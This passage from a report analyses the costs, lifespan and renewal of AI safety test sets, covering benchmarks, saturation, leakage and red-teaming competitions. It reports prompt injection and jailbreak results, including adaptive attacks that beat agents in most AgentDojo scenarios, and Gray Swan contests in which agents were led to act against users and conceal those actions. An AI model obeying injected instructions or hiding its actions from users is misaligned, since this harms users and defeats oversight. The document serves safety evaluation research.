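The paper treats 2.5% as the upper limit on label errors among the safety prompts, which is too optimistic. Five disagreements in a sample of 200 are compatible with a disagreement rate of up to about 5.7%, and labels that agree can both be wrong. A full check was probably affordable. At one minute per label and $15 an hour, the 400 safety labels would cost $100, and two labels for all 1,768 prompts would cost $884.

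The paper's safety rates are inconsistent, so they can't establish how often the generated prompts succeed. Gemma-3-27B, one of Google's open models, has a safety rate of 85.5% in one table and 13.5% in another, both attributed to the same judge. Other models also have conflicting rates.

To test privacy, *SSP-Bench* uses a simpler program that inserts invented personal details into legal and medical documents and combines each document with one of six fixed tasks. The final set has 5,000 prompts. A program can search the replies for the exact details inserted, so judging costs almost nothing. The search can miss a phone number if the model changes its format, but a second check with a language model as the judge gave similar rankings.

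People chose the six tasks, and that choice affected the result more than any other decision. Models revealed the private details in 94% of replies to one task and 15% of replies to another. The average over all six was 67%, but it would have been 86% without the two tasks that had the lowest rates. Generating another 5,000 prompts from the same tasks wouldn't correct a poor choice of tasks.

This kind of planning can take a lot of work. The seven strategies in Seed2Harvest came from an analysis of 3,748 human-written prompts. Assuming one minute per prompt and $50 an hour, the reading alone would cost about $3,100, or 11 cents for each prompt in the expanded set. Another project could reuse the strategies, which would spread the cost over more prompts.

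### Which risks researchers have measured

Researchers have measured some of what is lost when a generator writes questions based on human examples. In the 2021 study of generated questions, they trained one model on about 117,600 human-written questions, including AdversarialQA, and another on about 87,600 generated ones. Even with the best generator, the second model scored 21.2 points lower on the middle part of AdversarialQA. The difference in training set size is unlikely to explain much of this gap, but faulty answers and missing types of question in the generated set could each do so.

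However, the generated questions were useful when added to human-written ones. Crowdworkers fooled a model trained on both 8.8% of the time, compared with 17.6% for a model trained without the generated questions. This supports using generated variants to extend a human-written set, but the result concerns training and doesn't show how many safety failures the variants would find.

People can sometimes fix a gap in the seeds if they notice it. Quaye and colleagues found that two of their seven strategies were poorly covered for stereotypes and hate, so they told the generators to add such prompts. They could find this gap because they had a grid of strategies and harms, but a harm that none of the original participants had thought of would have had no row in the grid.

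The evidence that suggestions narrow people's ideas is indirect. In the experiment by Bartolo and colleagues, all six adversarial settings with suggested answers produced weaker training data for other subjects and sources than unassisted adversarial writing did (scores of 55.2 to 56.4, compared with 58.8). Assisted workers may have explored less, but poorer questions could also explain the gap. A direct test would randomly assign people to write with or without suggestions and count the distinct harms each group covered. A cautious developer can ask testers to write several prompts before showing them any suggestions.

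None of these experiments measured how readily reviewers approve faulty drafts. Bartolo and colleagues used separate validators, so a worker who accepted a bad suggestion couldn't also approve it. The researchers recorded how often workers requested suggestions, which doesn't show how carefully the workers read them. The validators' agreement was only moderate (a kappa of 0.46), so some faulty questions may have passed both stages.

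A developer can measure this risk by mixing drafts with known faults into the reviewers' normal work. If reviewers approve 20 of 100 such drafts, their true approval rate for drafts with similar faults is probably between 13% and 29%. Reading the 100 drafts at 30 seconds each costs $12.50, not counting the time to prepare them. The faults should resemble the generator's real mistakes, because reviewers who catch obvious errors may still miss subtle ones.

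## How long a test set lasts and what renewal costs

A developer can run one test set on many models, so the cost per result depends on both the cost of writing the prompts and how long the set stays useful. *The Scales of Justitia* (2025), a survey of safety evaluation, explains that fixed sets lose value because developers fix the failures that the prompts exposed, the prompts end up in training data, and attackers adopt methods that the set doesn't contain. A model can then pass the set and still fail on new prompts.

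### The cost of an informative result

One way to account for this is to spread the cost over the evaluations that still tell models apart:

**cost per informative use = (creation cost + upkeep) / number of model evaluations before the set stops separating models**

In the following invented example, a developer evaluates 30 model versions a year. Each evaluation means running the whole set on one model. Upkeep includes correcting faulty prompts, controlling access and checking for leaks. The fees for running the prompts are extra.

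| | Private set | Public set |
|---|---|---|
| Creation | $60,000 | $12,000 |
| Upkeep | $12,000 | $600 |
| Useful life | 3 years | about 5 months |
| Informative evaluations | 90 | 12 |
| **Cost per informative use** | **$800** | **$1,050** |

The private set costs five times as much to create but about a quarter less per informative use. If it leaked after a year, the developer would have spent $64,000 on 30 evaluations, or $2,133 each. Publishing a set also lets other organisations use it, a benefit the table leaves out. If they ran 50 evaluations on the public set before it wore out, the cost per use would fall to $203, although the developer who paid for it would still have only 12 results.

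The developer has to guess in advance how many informative evaluations a test set will provide. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, leaves open whether benchmarks are wearing out faster than they used to. It also points out that replacing a benchmark costs more than writing the new one, because users have to adopt it and agree on how to run it. An old set that every model passes can still be worth running, since a failure would show that a new version had become worse.

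### Leakage and saturation

A much lower score on new prompts is one sign that a model has adapted to published ones. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) tested guardrail models, which are filters that decide whether a prompt is harmful. Qwen3Guard-8B had the best score on 1,300 published prompts, classifying 91.0% correctly, but it classified only 33.8% correctly on 145 prompts that the researchers created for the study. They suggest that it had overfitted to the published sets or seen them in training. However, the published prompts were openly harmful, while the new ones used a context to disguise the request, so part of the gap may be because the new prompts were harder. Testing the filter on new, openly harmful prompts would have distinguished between the two explanations.

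A set can also wear out because the best models all get nearly the same score, which is called saturation. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, measured it from the scores of the top five models:

**saturation index = e^(−R²), where R = (best score − fifth-best score) / standard error of the difference**

The index is close to 1 when chance could explain the gap between the models and close to 0 when it couldn't. Of 60 widely used benchmarks, 29 had an index of at least 0.7, which the researchers class as high. These benchmarks test abilities such as reasoning and coding, so they are only a rough guide to safety sets.

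The count of 29 also depends on how Akhtar and colleagues calculated the standard error. Because the benchmarks differ widely in size, they used the square root of the number of questions rather than the number itself. For example, if the best model handles 99% of 400 prompts safely and the fifth-best handles 97%, the index is 0.02 when calculated with 400 and 0.81 when calculated with its square root, 20. When they repeated the analysis with the full numbers, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same band, out of five, although their order changed little.

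The comparisons between benchmarks are therefore more reliable than the count. Large benchmarks were less saturated than small ones. Old benchmarks were more saturated than new ones, though the simple difference by age was not statistically significant. A developer can delay saturation by writing more prompts. Quadrupling the number of prompts halves the ordinary standard error, which makes smaller differences between models detectable.

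### What a fixed attack misses

A larger set doesn't help if all the prompts use an attack that models have learned to resist. Nasr and colleagues tested a fixed attack template and the search program they had also compared with human competitors on AI agents in 80 AgentDojo scenarios. The table gives the share of scenarios in which each attack succeeded when the agent had no added defence.

| Target model | Fixed template | Adaptive search |
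|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | 100% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0% | 75% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 35% | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign 70B | 5% | 96% |

Some of the search's advantage comes from repetition, but when it succeeded, it needed a median of only 13 of the 800 allowed queries for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 58 for GPT-5 Mini.

The template succeeded in none of the 80 scenarios against GPT-5 Mini, which suggests that its true success rate against that model is below about 4%. Testing more scenarios would only have confirmed that this template rarely works, and would have provided no information about the attacks that the search found.

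MetaSecAlign is a version of Llama 3.3 that its developers trained to resist template attacks. The fixed template succeeded against it one seventh as often as against the original model, but the search succeeded almost as often as it did against the original. A developer who tested only with the fixed template would have greatly overestimated the benefit of the training.

Google and OpenAI have since released newer models, so these percentages don't describe current products, but they show why a low attack success rate on an old test set is weak evidence of safety. A high rate is more informative, because a model that still fails on old, well-known attacks is vulnerable.

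### Renewal by people

Developers can keep a set current by paying people to attack each new generation of models. On Dynabench, a research platform from 2021, people worked in rounds, writing examples to fool the latest model. Akhtar and colleagues suggest that such updating helps a benchmark resist saturation, but they base this on a few examples rather than a statistical test.

Each success tends to take more work in later rounds if the models improve. In the 2021 study of generated questions, crowdworkers fooled the improved model half as often as the earlier one, so each success took about twice as many questions.

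One recent round, Gray Swan's Agent Red Teaming Challenge, was a prize competition that ran for a month in spring 2025 (*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, 2025). Gray Swan's later prize competition, the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, lasted three weeks (*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*).

| | Agent Red Teaming Challenge | Indirect Prompt Injection Arena |
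|---|---|---|
| Prize pool | $171,800 | $40,000 |
| Participants | almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Attempts | 1.8 million | 272,000 |
| Successful attacks | about 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Attacks kept for the benchmark | 4,700 | 2,679 |
| Prize money per success | $2.77 | $4.63 |
| Prize money per attack kept | $36.55 | $14.93 |

Success was harder in the second competition, where the agent usually also had to hide its actions from the user. The last row depends largely on how many attacks the organisers kept for each model and forbidden behaviour, which was up to five in the first competition and up to nine in the second. The prize money excludes platform, model and staff costs.

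In the second competition, successes rose roughly in proportion to attempts until the end, so participants weren't running out of attacks. The success rate ranged from 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. If every model were as robust as Claude Opus 4.5, the same prize pool would buy far fewer successful attacks.

The organisers planned a new round every quarter, with new scenarios and the latest models. By August 2026 they had held six, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). If each round offered $40,000 in prizes, the six would total $240,000.

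### Renewal by generators

A generator can produce a new version for much less. *Jailbreak Distillation* (Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues, 2025) started with 200 harmful requests from HarmBench, used existing attack programs to rewrite them to succeed against four small open models, and kept the 500 prompts that worked on the most models. A developer can renew the set by rerunning the process with newer models or attacks.

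The researchers then tried the selected prompts on ten other models. On average, 82% succeeded, compared with 53% of prompts chosen at random from the same pool and 18% of HarmBench's own prompts. But selecting for success made the set worse at comparing models. It clearly separated 71% of the model pairs, while the random selection separated 87%. Choosing the best prompts for each request in turn gave a success rate of 73% and separated 84% of pairs. That method is probably the better choice for a developer who wants to compare models.

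*Automated Safety Benchmarking* (2026) describes a similar system that builds safety tests combining pictures and text. Building a set took a week and cost $1.34 in model fees, counting the open models that produced the tests as free. Renting one machine for the week at $2 an hour would add $336, and four hours of an engineer's time at $100 an hour would add $400. Even then, the total would be under 2% of the prize pool for the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena. *SafetyFlow* (2025), which uses seven agents to build a set without human work, also lists rapid updates as one of its advantages.

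Rerunning Jailbreak Distillation with the same 200 requests only tests the same harms again, as with other methods that expand a set of seeds. The new test set also relies on known attack methods, which developers can train their models to resist. In a competition, the organisers can write new scenarios and participants can invent new attack methods, so it may be worth paying for a competition occasionally and using a generator in between.

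### Keeping scores comparable

If an old model fails on 10% of version 1 and a new model fails on 14% of version 2, the new model may be less safe, or version 2 may be harder. The simplest way to find out is to run the old model on version 2. At the 1.3 cents per attempt in the earlier example, 2,000 prompts would cost about $26. If the provider has withdrawn the old model, the developer can only compare results on prompts that both versions contain.

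This comparison needs many shared prompts. With 500 shared prompts and a failure rate of about 10%, the difference between the two models has a margin of error of almost four points, as large as the gap the developer is trying to explain. With 2,000, the margin is about two points. But keeping more old prompts means renewing less of the set, and the old prompts are also the most likely to have leaked. If the new model was trained on them, it will do unusually well on the shared part, and version 2 will look harder than it is.

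Model rankings may change less than scores when a test set is renewed. When Zhang and colleagues built a new version without any of the original prompts, the old and new rankings of ten models had a correlation of 0.82 (Kendall's tau), which means 4 of the 45 pairs of models changed order.

A new version can also be unfair to the model that people or programs attacked while building it. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) reports this for two sets of language questions that people had written to beat particular models. The questions generally lowered scores, but disproportionately for the attacked models. The attacks from the Agent Red Teaming Challenge likewise succeeded most often against the models they were written for.

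Suppose two equally safe models each fail on 500 of 10,000 prompts, and 200 of those prompts are the same for both. On a test set made from the first model's 500 failures, the first model fails on 100% of prompts and the second on 40%. If the developer instead takes 250 failures at random from each model, both fail on about 70%.

Zhang and colleagues checked for this kind of bias by rebuilding their set without one family of models at a time. Success rates against other members of the removed family changed by at most 1.6 percentage points. This suggests that the set is fair to newer or larger relatives of the models used to build it, but it doesn't show that the set is fair to the models used to build it.

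### Keeping prompts private

Developers can also make a test set last longer by keeping some prompts secret. *Safety Assessment of Chinese Large Language Models* (2023) describes an early set of about 8,900 human-written prompts, three quarters of them private. Writers earned double pay when a prompt triggered a failure, and a leak would have wasted that expense.

*AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes a more elaborate arrangement by MLCommons, an industry association. Three suppliers provided prompts, and MLCommons randomly drew 12,000 for practice and another 12,000 for official grading. It published a tenth of the practice set, offers the rest on request and keeps the official set confidential. At $3.57 per valid human-written prompt, the price in the earlier invented example, the 24,000 prompts would cost about $86,000.

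The random draw makes training on the practice set detectable. If a model gives unsafe replies to 5% of official prompts, its rate on the practice set would rarely differ by more than about 0.6 percentage points by chance, assuming the prompts are independent. A much lower rate on the practice set would suggest that the model has adapted to it. To detect overfitting to the official set, MLCommons keeps more prompts in reserve and can rotate them in.

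Keeping a test set private only partly protects it. Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference in saturation between public and private benchmarks, but their sample included only four private ones, too few to show that secrecy has no effect. A developer can adjust a model to a private set without reading the prompts, by checking the model's score after every change. Testing a model on its provider's servers also sends the provider the prompts, so they stay private only if the provider agrees not to keep them or train on them.

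Some organisers share private attacks deliberately. Gray Swan withholds most of the attacks from its Indirect Prompt Injection Arena and runs the full set on request, but it gives each participating laboratory the attacks on that laboratory's models. The laboratory can then fix the weaknesses, after which those attacks no longer test its models independently.

Private prompts also get less outside scrutiny, so the organiser has to find the faulty ones. For *AILuminate*, fifteen volunteers each checked 30 to 50 prompts for realism, at most 750 in total across four languages.
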